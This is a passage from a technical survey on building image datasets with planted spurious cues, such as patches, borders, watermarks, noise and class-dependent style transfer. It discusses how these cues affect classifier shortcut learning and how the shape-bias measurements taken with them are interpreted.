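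Researchers mostly use this dataset to test methods that are given a mask of the irrelevant pixels. Drawing such masks on photographs is slow work, but whoever plants a patch knows exactly where it is. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty to the training error:

$$\lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how much the network's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Multiplying it by the mask m keeps only the gradient values for the patch's pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In Ghitu and colleagues' tests, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 85.4%. The strongest of their own methods, which limits the size of the gradient across a range of changes to the patch, reached 94.7%.

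They also damaged the masks on purpose. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because it also trains the network to ignore part of the digit. Shrinking the masks had little effect on their own methods. Results with perfect masks may therefore be better than results with hand-drawn ones.

Ghitu and colleagues built DecoyDERM in the same way, putting a coloured patch in the corner of small photographs of skin lesions. A convolutional network with standard training scored 50.3% on average and 48.4% in the worst group, no better than guessing between two classes. The best method reached 78.1% in the worst group.

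The Decoy-MNIST network kept some of its ability to recognise digits, whereas the DecoyDERM network seems to have learned only the patch. This is possibly because the Decoy-MNIST network has a single hidden layer and must learn about each corner separately, while DecoyDERM's convolutional network applies the same detectors across the whole image. The images and the number of classes also differ, so this comparison can't establish that the type of network is the cause.

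### Coloured borders

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a border four pixels wide in one of ten colours. They trained a small convolutional network at four correlation strengths and tested it on photographs without borders:

| p | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1 | 10.2% |

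At p = 1, the network does no better than guessing, because no training image has a border that conflicts with its label. Accuracy rises to 58.5% when just 5% of training images are exceptions.

With ten classes, p = 0.5 is already a strong correlation, so the 78.2% is not a baseline without a shortcut. A four-pixel border also covers 32² − 24² = 448 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or 44%. If the border replaces the edge of the photograph, that part of the scene is missing in training and appears only in the test. Some of the errors could come from this change instead of from reliance on the colour. Testing on images with randomly coloured borders would remove this difference between training and test.

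Results on the same dataset vary widely with training choices. At p = 0.95, Truong and Truong varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.001 to 1. Accuracy without borders was 58% to 69% at the weakest settings and 26% to 44% at the strongest. They also compared larger networks, with a single run each. A ResNet-18 scored 78.1% with batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal values, 69.8% without any normalisation and 50.5% with a variant called group normalisation. A score on planted data depends on the network and its settings as well as the cue, so results from two papers that use the same borders may not be comparable.

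### Making the cue easier or harder

Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoMNIST so that a designer can adjust the difficulty of the cue as well as its correlation with the class. They grouped the ten digits into five classes of two consecutive digits and gave each class a background colour that appears in 99.5% of its training images. Two settings control the difficulty. "Magnitude" is the size of the coloured area. "Variance" is the size of the region from which the coloured pixels are chosen. Increasing it keeps the number of coloured pixels the same but makes the pattern differ more from image to image.

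They trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and measured worst-group accuracy. Group DRO and JTT are the mitigation methods described earlier for Waterbirds.

| Cue | Standard training | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large area | 0.0% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Medium area | 66.0% | 90.4% | 65.0% |
| Small area | 97.0% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Low variance | 44.6% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Medium variance | 44.3% | 91.4% | 75.1% |
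| High variance | 86.4% | 92.3% | 32.5% |

With a large coloured area, standard training got every image in the worst group wrong and still averaged 99.5% accuracy, the same as a rule based on colour alone would score. When the area was small and p was the same, there was hardly any shortcut left to mitigate, and standard training did slightly better than both methods.

JTT became unstable when the cue was harder to learn. At high variance, its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 44 points across runs. With an easy cue, the images that JTT's first model misclassifies are nearly the same set as the images in the minority groups, but with a harder cue, that model also misclassifies many ordinary images.

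Joshi and colleagues then mislabelled a few training images. With only 0.1% wrong labels and a large coloured area, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.8% to 56.9%. So few errors can have a large effect because group DRO gives extra weight to the minority groups, which are very small. The exceptions make up 0.5% of a class and are spread over four colours, so each minority group holds 0.125% of a class. A mislabelled image keeps the colour of its old class and therefore joins a minority group of its new one. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, each minority group receives another 0.025% of a class, and one image in six there has the wrong label.

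The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST does not have this effect. The program chooses the colour after flipping the label, so wrong labels occur at the same rate in every group. Designers who add label noise should say whether they flipped the labels before or after adding the cue.

### Noise and squares in medical images

Scanners leave characteristic noise over a whole image, while hospital tags and treatment devices appear in one place. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) imitated both kinds of cue using 2,914 chest X-rays, half showing a collapsed lung, and 1,120 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. The cue was random noise between 0 and 0.15 on every pixel, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place.

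They measured how often a ResNet-18 detected the disease when the cue matched the training correlation and when it conflicted with it. The table gives the difference between the two rates for the X-rays, in percentage points. CutMix is the rectangle-pasting method from the UrbanCars tests.

| Correlation in training | Method | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Standard | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
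| 75% | Standard | 44.5 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| 95% | Standard | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| 100% | Standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 100% | CutMix | 99.3 | 50.3 | 12.6 |

The gap grew with the strength of the correlation for all three cues. CutMix nearly removed the gap for the moving square, halved it for the fixed square and did not reduce it for the noise. A pasted rectangle can cover a square or carry one into an image of the other class, but noise remains everywhere outside the rectangle. The cues ranked in the same order on the skin photographs. A designer could therefore judge CutMix good or useless depending on whether the test used only patches or only noise.

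The row without a cue shows how much of each gap comes from damage to the picture. The network in that row was trained without a planted cue, so squares hardly affected it, but noise changed its detection rate by 13.1 points. For the skin lesions, noise changed the rate by 40.9 points. This is more than the 25.3 points measured after standard training with noise at 75%, so the latter is not evidence of a shortcut. Noise hides fine texture, which is a core feature in these images. Researchers who plant noise therefore need a model trained on clean data as a control, or a training set in which noise occurs equally often in both classes.

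The noise probably also adds a second cue, brightness. If the program adds values between 0 and 0.15 to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises the average brightness by 0.075, or about 19 steps out of 255. A network could use that increase without detecting the noise itself. Drawing the values from −0.075 to 0.075 would remove the shift, except where the result goes beyond black or white.

Boland and colleagues also attached small classifiers to the inner layers of the networks. Training with noise made these classifiers overconfident from the earliest layers on, while training with squares made them overconfident mainly in later layers. This fits the idea that a network can detect noise from a few neighbouring pixels but has to combine more of the image to recognise a square.

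Their mitigation method uses this finding. They trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the original images, all free of the cue, then trained a second network on the altered images while pushing its inner layers to match the teacher's. At a correlation of 100%, the gaps for squares fell to between 3 and 8 points in both datasets. The gap for noise fell to 6.8 points for skin lesions but only to 37.7 for X-rays. A hospital may not have the cue-free images this method needs, though a benchmark designer always does.

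### ImageNet-W: a watermark from real data

Networks learn the planted cues described so far during the experiment, but Li and colleagues found one that networks had already learned from ImageNet and added it to test images. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of those validation photographs, compared with 76% accuracy across all 1,000 classes.

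ImageNet-W adds a transparent watermark to the centre of every validation image, with the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times. The text differs from that of the original watermarks because the networks responded to the presence of a watermark regardless of its wording.

The test has two measures. One is the change in accuracy over all classes, which falls if the watermark misleads the model. The other is the change in accuracy on cartons, which rises if the model treats the watermark as evidence for a carton. These are some of the results from 2023:

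| Model | Accuracy, no watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The drop in accuracy across all classes overstates how much the ResNet-50 relies on the watermark as a sign of a carton. Accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability the model gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the lost correct answers must have gone to other classes. The watermark covers the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, so it probably also made many objects harder to recognise. A control image with equally large lettering unrelated to cartons would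 separate the two effects.

The increase in accuracy on cartons is better evidence, because covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and small differences between models are weak evidence.

CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of web images used to train one of the CLIP versions they tested. A larger dataset therefore doesn't necessarily remove such a cue, because similar photographs keep turning up on the web. The model trained on stylised images shows the trade-off they had seen with UrbanCars. Researchers use such training to reduce reliance on texture, but this model's accuracy on cartons changed more than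 that of any other model in the table.

### When image processing removes the cue

Most training programs randomly alter each image before passing it to the network. This step, called augmentation, can destroy a planted cue without producing an error message.

Suppose a designer puts a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the upper-left corner of a 256 × 256 pixel image, and a model trains on random 224 × 224 pixel crops. A crop can start at any of 33 rows and 33 columns, which gives 1,089 positions. Only one of these crops contains the whole patch. A crop contains at least one pixel of the patch if it starts within the first 16 rows and the first 16 columns, as 256 of them do.

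| Patch in the crop | Positions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.1% |
| Cut off | 255 | 23.4% |
| Absent | 833 | 76.5% |

Some of the patch is visible in 23.5% of crops, and in those it still matches the class 95% of the time. In the other 76.5%, a rule based on the patch is right half the time. Its training accuracy is therefore 0.235 × 0.95 + 0.765 × 0.5, or 60.6%, instead of the intended 95%.

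The problem is worse at test time, because the usual central crop removes the entire patch. A network that had learned to rely on the patch would then score the same on matching and conflicting images, and the designer might conclude that it uses no shortcut. *Exactly* equal accuracies are a sign of this mistake, because the network receives identical pixels in both cases. Moving the patch at least 32 pixels from every edge keeps it in all crops, but adding it after cropping is safer.

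Truong and Truong also used random crops, after adding four pixels of padding around each image, but the border colour always stays visible because every crop leaves at least one horizontal and one vertical side of the border at full width.

Other processing steps cause similar trouble:

- **Flipping.** Mirroring half of the images does no harm when the colour of a patch is the cue. If the cue is whether the patch is on the left or the right, flipping reduces any p to 0.5.
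- **Changing colours.** Ten evenly spaced hues are 36 degrees apart on the colour wheel. A random shift of up to 36 degrees either way makes half of the patches look closer to a neighbouring hue. With p = 0.95, the nearest hue then matches the class in only about 48% of images. That is still far above the 10% expected by chance, so the shortcut gets weaker but doesn't disappear.
- **Changing brightness.** Ten grey shades from 0 to 255 are about 28 steps apart. A random change of up to 20% moves a shade of 198 by as much as 40 steps but a shade of 28 by less than 6. The cue stays clear for classes with dark patches and becomes blurred for those with light ones, so the correlation is no longer equally strong in all classes.
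- **Resizing.** Reducing a 256-pixel image to 32 pixels by averaging merges 64 pixels into one. A single white pixel on a grey of 100 then raises the result by about 2.4 steps. If the program instead keeps one pixel in 64, a cue at a fixed place either survives in every image or vanishes from all of them. Averaging also reduces independent noise to an eighth of its strength, but any shift in brightness stays.
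- **Compression.** The JPEG format discards fine detail and usually stores colour at half the resolution, so it weakens noise and single coloured pixels most. It can also add a cue. If the designer alters and saves again only the images of one class, those files have gone through compression twice, and a network may be able to detect that. All images should go through the same saving step, preferably in a format without losses.
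- **Greyscale.** Converting an image to grey doesn't remove every colour cue. In the usual conversion, pure red becomes a grey of 76 and pure green a grey of 150, so the two classes still differ. A darker green with a value of 130 also becomes 76, and the cue then disappears.

A patch can also weaken the core feature by hiding it. If patches cover the decisive part of the object in 10% of the images, a two-class rule based on the object gets 90% right and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 95%. A cue with p = 0.95 is just as accurate, so a network gains little advantage from using the object instead. Testing the clean-trained model on images with random patches reveals this problem, as it did for the medical noise.

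The effects of augmentation can be hard to predict. Boland and colleagues trained with random flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees. With a fixed square at a correlation of 100%, this cut the gap from 77.7 to 16.1 points for skin lesions, but only from 100 to 97.9 for X-rays. A practical check is to save a thousand training images after augmentation and measure how well the cue predicts the class in them.

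### Easy cues and real ones

Experiments with cues planted in pixels take little compute. Truong and Truong completed 13 training runs with coloured borders in about six hours on one graphics processor. The designer also gets an exact p, exact masks and a clean copy of every image, all of which are harder to get from compositing. The method therefore suits studies of how reliance on a cue changes with its strength or size.

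The main objection is that the cues are too easy to learn. A bright square in a fixed corner has no counterpart in most photographs, and Dembinsky and colleagues' network relied on such a patch even at strengths where it mostly ignored the background. Changing only the size of the coloured area in SpuCoMNIST raised worst-group accuracy under standard training from 0% to 97%, which partly answers the objection. Testing several sizes shows how easy the cue must be before a mitigation method is needed, or before the method fails, whereas a result at one size provides little evidence about cues in general.

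Some planted cues resemble cues found in real images. Watermarks appear in photographs of cartons, metal tokens in X-rays, and coloured patches next to about half of the benign lesions in one collection of skin photographs. Ghitu and colleagues tested the same methods on that collection and on DecoyDERM, which has similar pictures with planted patches. Standard training had the lowest worst-group accuracy on both, at 51.7% with the real patches and 48.4% with the planted ones. The best method on the real patches, at 78.2%, came fifth of eight on the planted ones, while the best method on the planted patches came second on the real ones. Results on the real patches varied by up to 12 points between runs, so some of this difference in ranking may be chance. For now, the planted patches look reliable enough to show that standard training has a problem, but not to choose between the better methods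 for fixing it.

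## Replacing textures by style transfer

Style transfer combines the layout of one picture (the content image) with the colours and fine patterns of another (the style image). This changes the surface of everything in the content image, whereas patches and watermarks leave most of a photograph unchanged.

Researchers choose the style in three ways, and only the last one in this table plants a correlation:

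| Design | Style for a photograph of an elephant | Class that the texture indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random style | A painting drawn at random | None |
| Cue conflict | A photograph full of clocks | Clock |
| Class-dependent style | The elephants' assigned style with probability p, otherwise another | Elephant, in a share p of images |

Random styles are for training a network that can't use texture as a shortcut, and cue-conflict images are for testing a trained model. Class-dependent styles add a shortcut to the training data, as the backgrounds and tints in the earlier sections do.

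### Iterative transfer and the Gram matrix

The original technique comes from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. It uses VGG, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of VGG has many channels, and each channel measures how strongly one feature, such as a diagonal stripe, is present at each position in the image. The style of a picture is the Gram matrix of these measurements, which has one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

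$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

F_ik is the value of channel i at position k. An entry is large when two features are strong in the same places.

Take a layer with two channels and two positions. Channel 1 has the values 1 and 2, and channel 2 has the values 3 and 4:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 11\\ 11 & 25\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry 11 is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4. If the two positions swap places, the channels become (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the entry is 2 × 4 + 1 × 3, which is still 11. The other entries don't change either, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. If only the values in channel 1 swap, the entry drops to 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur, which is roughly what people mean by texture.

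To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{content}} + \beta\,L_{\text{style}}$$

L_content compares the new picture with the content image, position by position, in one of VGG's higher layers. L_style compares the Gram matrices of the new picture and the style image in five layers. Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no picture satisfies both perfectly, so the weights α and β determine the compromise. With a strong emphasis on style, hardly anything of the content image remains.

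### AdaIN

The iterative method needs hundreds of adjustments for every picture. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced them with a single pass through a network. Their method, AdaIN, runs both images through the first layers of VGG. It then shifts and stretches each channel of the content image x until its mean μ and standard deviation σ match those of the same channel in the style image y:

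$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in the content image, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the style image. A value of 3 is two standard deviations above the content mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. The position with the highest value still has the highest value afterwards, which helps preserve the layout. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered values back into an image.

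A strength setting, also called α, mixes the old values with the new ones before decoding:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(x, y)$$

With α = 0.5, the value in the example becomes 6, halfway between 3 and 9. With α = 1, the picture gets the full style. With α = 0, the decoder reconstructs the photograph, which makes a useful control image because it has gone through the same networks without getting a new texture. A larger α means more style in AdaIN but more content in the iterative method.

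On the same graphics processor, Huang and Belongie measured 14.19 seconds per 256-pixel image for the iterative method and 0.027 seconds for AdaIN, including the time to process the style image. At these speeds, stylizing the roughly 1.3 million images in ImageNet would take about seven months with the iterative method and ten hours with AdaIN.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet is the best-known dataset with random styles. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made it by applying AdaIN to every training and validation image in ImageNet:

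1. Take the 79,434 paintings of Painter by Numbers, a public collection, and leave out any smaller than 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Cut the largest possible square from each painting and reduce it to 224 × 224 pixels.
3. For each ImageNet photograph, draw one painting at random.
4. Apply its style once, with α = 1.0, and keep the photograph's label.

Each painting is sampled about 17 times on average, mostly for photographs of different classes, so its brushwork and palette don't help predict the class.

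A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary photographs and 16.4% on stylised ones. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.) After training on stylised images, it scored 79.0% on stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary ones. The 82.6% suggests that the network could apply what it had learned from stylised images to photographs, but some of that accuracy may be left over from earlier training, because Geirhos and colleagues started all of these networks from versions already trained on ImageNet.

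### Checking that local texture is gone

A low score on stylised images doesn't prove that the useful texture has gone, because the images are also unfamiliar and some outlines are damaged. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a separate check with BagNets, networks limited to small patches. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built them from a ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so each output depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every class for each patch and averages the scores over the image. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result, so a BagNet can use fur or feathers but not the position of the head relative to the legs.

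If stylisation removes local texture, a BagNet should do badly on stylised images even after training on them, while an ordinary network can still learn the shapes. These are the top-5 accuracies from 2018:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on stylised images | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 13.9 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 |
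| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 51.0 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 60.0 |

Unfamiliar images can't explain these losses, because each network was tested on the kind of image it had trained on. The loss also grows steadily as the patches shrink, as expected if the missing information was local. Even with 9-pixel patches, accuracy stays above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so some local evidence about the class remains. The 48.9% for the largest patches is harder to interpret, because a 33-pixel patch may contain an eye or a small wheel, which is part of the object's shape.

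The check also covers small cues other than texture. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because many photographs show anglers holding up their catch. Stylisation may make the fingers unrecognisable, and a BagNet would then lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to the fish's texture.

### The cue-conflict images

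For their main test, Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday classes, such as cats, bicycles, bottles and clocks. The shapes came from 160 photographs of whole objects, ten per class. The photographs' white backgrounds improved the style transfer and removed the scene as a cue. The textures came from 48 other pictures, three per class. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A single bottle has no comparable surface, so its "texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side.

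They replaced any source image that one of four standard networks misclassified. Otherwise, a network might fail to name the texture simply because it could not recognise the texture's source image.

The 160 shapes and 48 textures could be combined in 7,680 ways. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of classes, for a total of 1,280, few enough for one person to classify in a 47-minute session. In 80 of these images, the shape and texture belong to the same class, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. Geirhos and colleagues left these 80 out of the analysis, but they could have served as controls, like the Mixed-Same images described earlier. Accuracy on them would show how much style transfer impairs classification when the texture matches the shape's class.

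That leaves 1,200 images with a conflict, the number given in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). The set was still in use in September 2026, when *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reported removing 230 same-class images from the original 1,280. That count doesn't match the published design, so the paper's scores may not be comparable with older ones.

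Geirhos and colleagues made these images with the iterative method instead of AdaIN. Speed hardly mattered, since 1,280 images take about five hours at 14 seconds each. They also wanted to test networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Such networks might have adapted to flaws specific to AdaIN images, and test images with the same flaws would then make them seem better at recognizing shapes than they were.

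### The 2018 results

The usual measure is shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that name either the shape class or the texture class. If a network names the shape in 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 720 and something else in 240, its shape bias is 240/960, or 25%, although it named the shape in only 20% of the images. Later research has criticised both the images and this ratio, as the next section explains.

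| Tested in 2018 | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 after training on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

Ten people in the main experiment were given neutral instructions to click on the category they saw. Ten others were told to ignore the texture and gave almost the same answers. Another ten were told to ignore the shape but still showed a substantial shape bias, so people's preference for shape doesn't seem to depend much on how they understand the task.

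The rise from 22.1% to 81% suggests that the preference for texture came from the training images, not the network's design. But training only on stylised images lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together and then on ordinary photographs alone raised it to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images was more robust to noise and low contrast but less robust to blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail, and that the network came to depend on sharp edges.

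They repeated the comparison with much simpler images, made by filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images. This doesn't overturn the main result, but the size of the preference depends partly on how the images are made. The filled silhouettes are also harder to compare with the other set because they lack contours inside the object, such as the line of a car door.

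### Giving each class its own style

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, used style transfer to plant a correlation. They took 12 datasets of subjects such as birds, aircraft, plants and satellite views, each with 20 classes, and collected 20 styles with 40 images per style. The styles include clouds and several schools of painting. With AdaIN, they made a version of every photograph in every style, so that 4,531 bird photographs became 90,620 images. A researcher can then create the correlation by choosing which images to keep:

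1. Choose K classes and K styles, and assign one style to each class.
2. Divide the photographs into training, validation and test sets (50%, 20% and 30%), keeping all versions of a photograph in the same set.
3. In the training set, keep every image in its class's assigned style, but only a fraction μ of the images in each other style.
4. Leave the styles balanced in the validation and test sets.

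For every 100 training images in the assigned style, a class has 100μ in each of the K − 1 other styles. The correlation strength is therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\mu}$$

With two classes and μ = 0.05, p is 0.952, almost the same as in Waterbirds. But p also depends on the number of classes. With μ fixed at 0.1 and equally large classes, the figures are:

| Classes and styles (K) | p | Share of the uncertainty about the class that the style removes |
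|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 43% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 12 | 0.48 | 22% |

One of Mussard and colleagues' main findings is that standard training caught up with the mitigation methods when K increased from 2 to 12 at μ = 0.1. At K = 12, none of the methods that work without group labels was significantly better than standard training on any of the eight datasets. They attribute this to the greater diversity of classes and styles. A simpler explanation is that the shortcut was weaker. As the table shows, a rule based on style alone would be right for 91% of the training images with two classes but only 48% with twelve.

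Separating the two explanations would require holding p constant while K changes, by setting μ = (1 − p)/((K − 1)p). For p = 0.95 and K = 12, μ is 0.0048. Even the stylised plant dataset, with about 750 training photographs per class, would then have only about four images in each minority group, and smaller datasets would have no images in most of their minority groups.

Having many groups also makes worst-group accuracy unreliable. Twelve classes and twelve styles make 144 groups, and the smallest datasets have at most about 24 validation images per group. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in every group, the lowest of 144 independent results would still be around 24% by chance. Mussard and colleagues found that choosing a model's settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, rather than the accuracy of the worst one, gave better worst-group test accuracy when K was 4 or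 more.

The split in step 2 separates the photographs but not the style images. Designers should also divide the 40 images of each style between the sets before stylising, for the same reason that they should divide the lake and forest images used behind pasted birds.

In some datasets, "style" refers to much simpler changes. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (2023) altered the colour, contrast, blur, saturation or rotation of handwritten digits and small photographs. Images from the first four of ten classes were changed with probability α, and images from the other six with probability 1 − α. Here α is the strength of the correlation and is unrelated to AdaIN's α. The paper tested values from 0.5 to 1 and reversed the two probabilities in the test set. The cue only separates the first four classes from the other six, so even at α = 1 a classifier using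 only this cue would identify the exact class in 20% of images.

### Choosing the styles and their strength

Painter by Numbers is very varied, but many of its paintings contain people, animals and buildings, and large local structures from them can end up in the stylised image. The Describable Textures Dataset is an alternative, with 5,640 texture images in 47 categories, but in a smaller collection each style image is used more often and is therefore easier to memorise. *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (2017) used both collections as sources of style.

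The training images can also supply the styles. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) blends pairs of randomly chosen training images. The same blended images can train a network to prefer shape, texture or both, depending on whether the label follows the shape image, the texture image or a mixture. *StyleAugment* (2021) also avoids using a fixed collection of textures. In Stylized-ImageNet, the styles come from paintings and don't indicate any class. Elephant skin on a cat, by contrast, indicates the wrong class, which gives the network explicit evidence against texture.

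Stylized-ImageNet needs a high α, because at lower settings some of the original texture remains and still predicts the class. In a class-dependent design, designers can vary α to change how easily a network detects the style while keeping p the same, much as varying the size of the coloured area did in SpuCoMNIST.

### Colour and resolution

Style transfer normally replaces colour as well as texture. When the style depends on the class, a network could therefore learn to classify images by colour instead of texture. A designer can test for this by training a simple classifier on only the average colour of each image. If it predicts the class about as well as the style label does, the dataset can't be used to show that a network relies on texture.

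Huang and Belongie describe how to preserve the photograph's colours by matching the style image's colours to them before transferring the style. This suits a class-dependent design, but in a random-style dataset the original colours, such as the green of the grass behind most cows, would still predict the class.

Small images leave too little room for both a shape and a texture. Mussard and colleagues found the 128-pixel images in their source collection too small for good results, so they made 256-pixel versions from the original photographs. The same style also looks finer on a larger image, because a brushstroke pattern that repeats every 16 pixels appears 14 times across a 224-pixel image and 28 times across a 448-pixel image. Photographs should be the same size in every class before stylisation, or the scale of the pattern could become an unplanned cue.

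Stylised images take little compute to make but a lot of storage. Geirhos provides the code for Stylized-ImageNet but no download of the full dataset, which takes up 134 GB, plus about 38 GB for the paintings. Training takes far more compute than stylising. Stylising the 2.9 million images in the full *Stylized Meta-Album* would take about 16 hours at 0.02 seconds each, while the main comparison of mitigation methods used about 5,000 GPU hours.

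### Checking that people can still recognise the object

Style transfer can destroy the core feature along with the texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that both people and networks found a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images hard to recognise. How much survives depends on the task, as Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, found by applying the Stylized-ImageNet code to four other datasets. These are the results for a ResNet-34, with top-5 accuracy for the last two rows:

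| Task | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained on ordinary, tested on stylised | Trained and tested on stylised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of dice | 99.9% | 50.7% | 99.5% |
| Dogs or cats | 99.2% | 87.4% | 96.0% |
| 120 dog breeds | 94.6% | 34.5% | 74.4% |
| 101 kinds of food | 92.9% | 18.2% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on the dice images fell by half at first, but almost all of it returned after training on stylised images. The shapes of the dice were evidently intact, and the network only had to adapt to the new surfaces. For dog breeds and food, accuracy stayed about 20 points lower even after this training. Coat and colour help to define a breed, and a soup has little shape beyond its bowl, so texture is partly a core feature for these classes. Treating it as a spurious cue makes the task harder for every model, including those that don't use a shortcut.

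The same doubt applies to one of the 12 datasets in *Stylized Meta-Album* because its classes are textures. Mussard and colleagues report very low worst-group accuracy on it for most methods. This may be partly because the models rely on the planted style, but the style transfer has also overwritten the texture that defines each class.

To select styles that leave the subject recognisable, they measured fidelity, defined as a classifier's accuracy on stylised images divided by its accuracy on the originals. They started with 50 styles and kept 20, all with a fidelity above 0.8. That threshold is fairly generous, since accuracy could fall from 90% to just over 72%. Because fidelity is averaged over classes, a style can also score well overall but make two kinds of sparrow look alike. If one style damages the images more than another, its groups will have low accuracy even when style and class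 are unrelated. Training a network on the balanced version (μ = 1) and comparing its accuracy across groups would show such differences.

A classifier can't replace human viewers, because it may learn to use faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. Geirhos and colleagues' procedure takes 2.2 seconds per image, including the time to click an answer. With two classes and two styles, one person could judge 100 images from each of the four groups in about 15 minutes. If people get about 90% right, the accuracy for each group has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether a style has made the objects unrecognisable.

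## What stylised images measure, and the stimuli proposed instead

ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% on the cue-conflict images became the best-known evidence that convolutional networks classify by texture. This interpretation assumes that each image combines the pure shape of one class with the pure texture of another, that the two are about equally easy to recognise, and that a network's choice between them shows what it uses on ordinary photographs. Critics have since tested all three assumptions.

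### Outlines and colours in the texture

Style transfer copies colours and short pieces of contour along with surface patterns. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, give the example of a boat with the "texture" of a chair. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair's outline, but the scoring counts this as a texture answer. The problem is probably worst for textures such as "bottle", which came from pictures of whole bottles.

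Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for such leaks by comparing, class by class, networks' accuracy on the stylised images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, shape accuracy should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, and texture accuracy with neither. Instead, shape accuracy correlated mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, and texture accuracy also correlated with accuracy on these shape tests. This is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one, because some classes may be easier for networks to recognise in any form.

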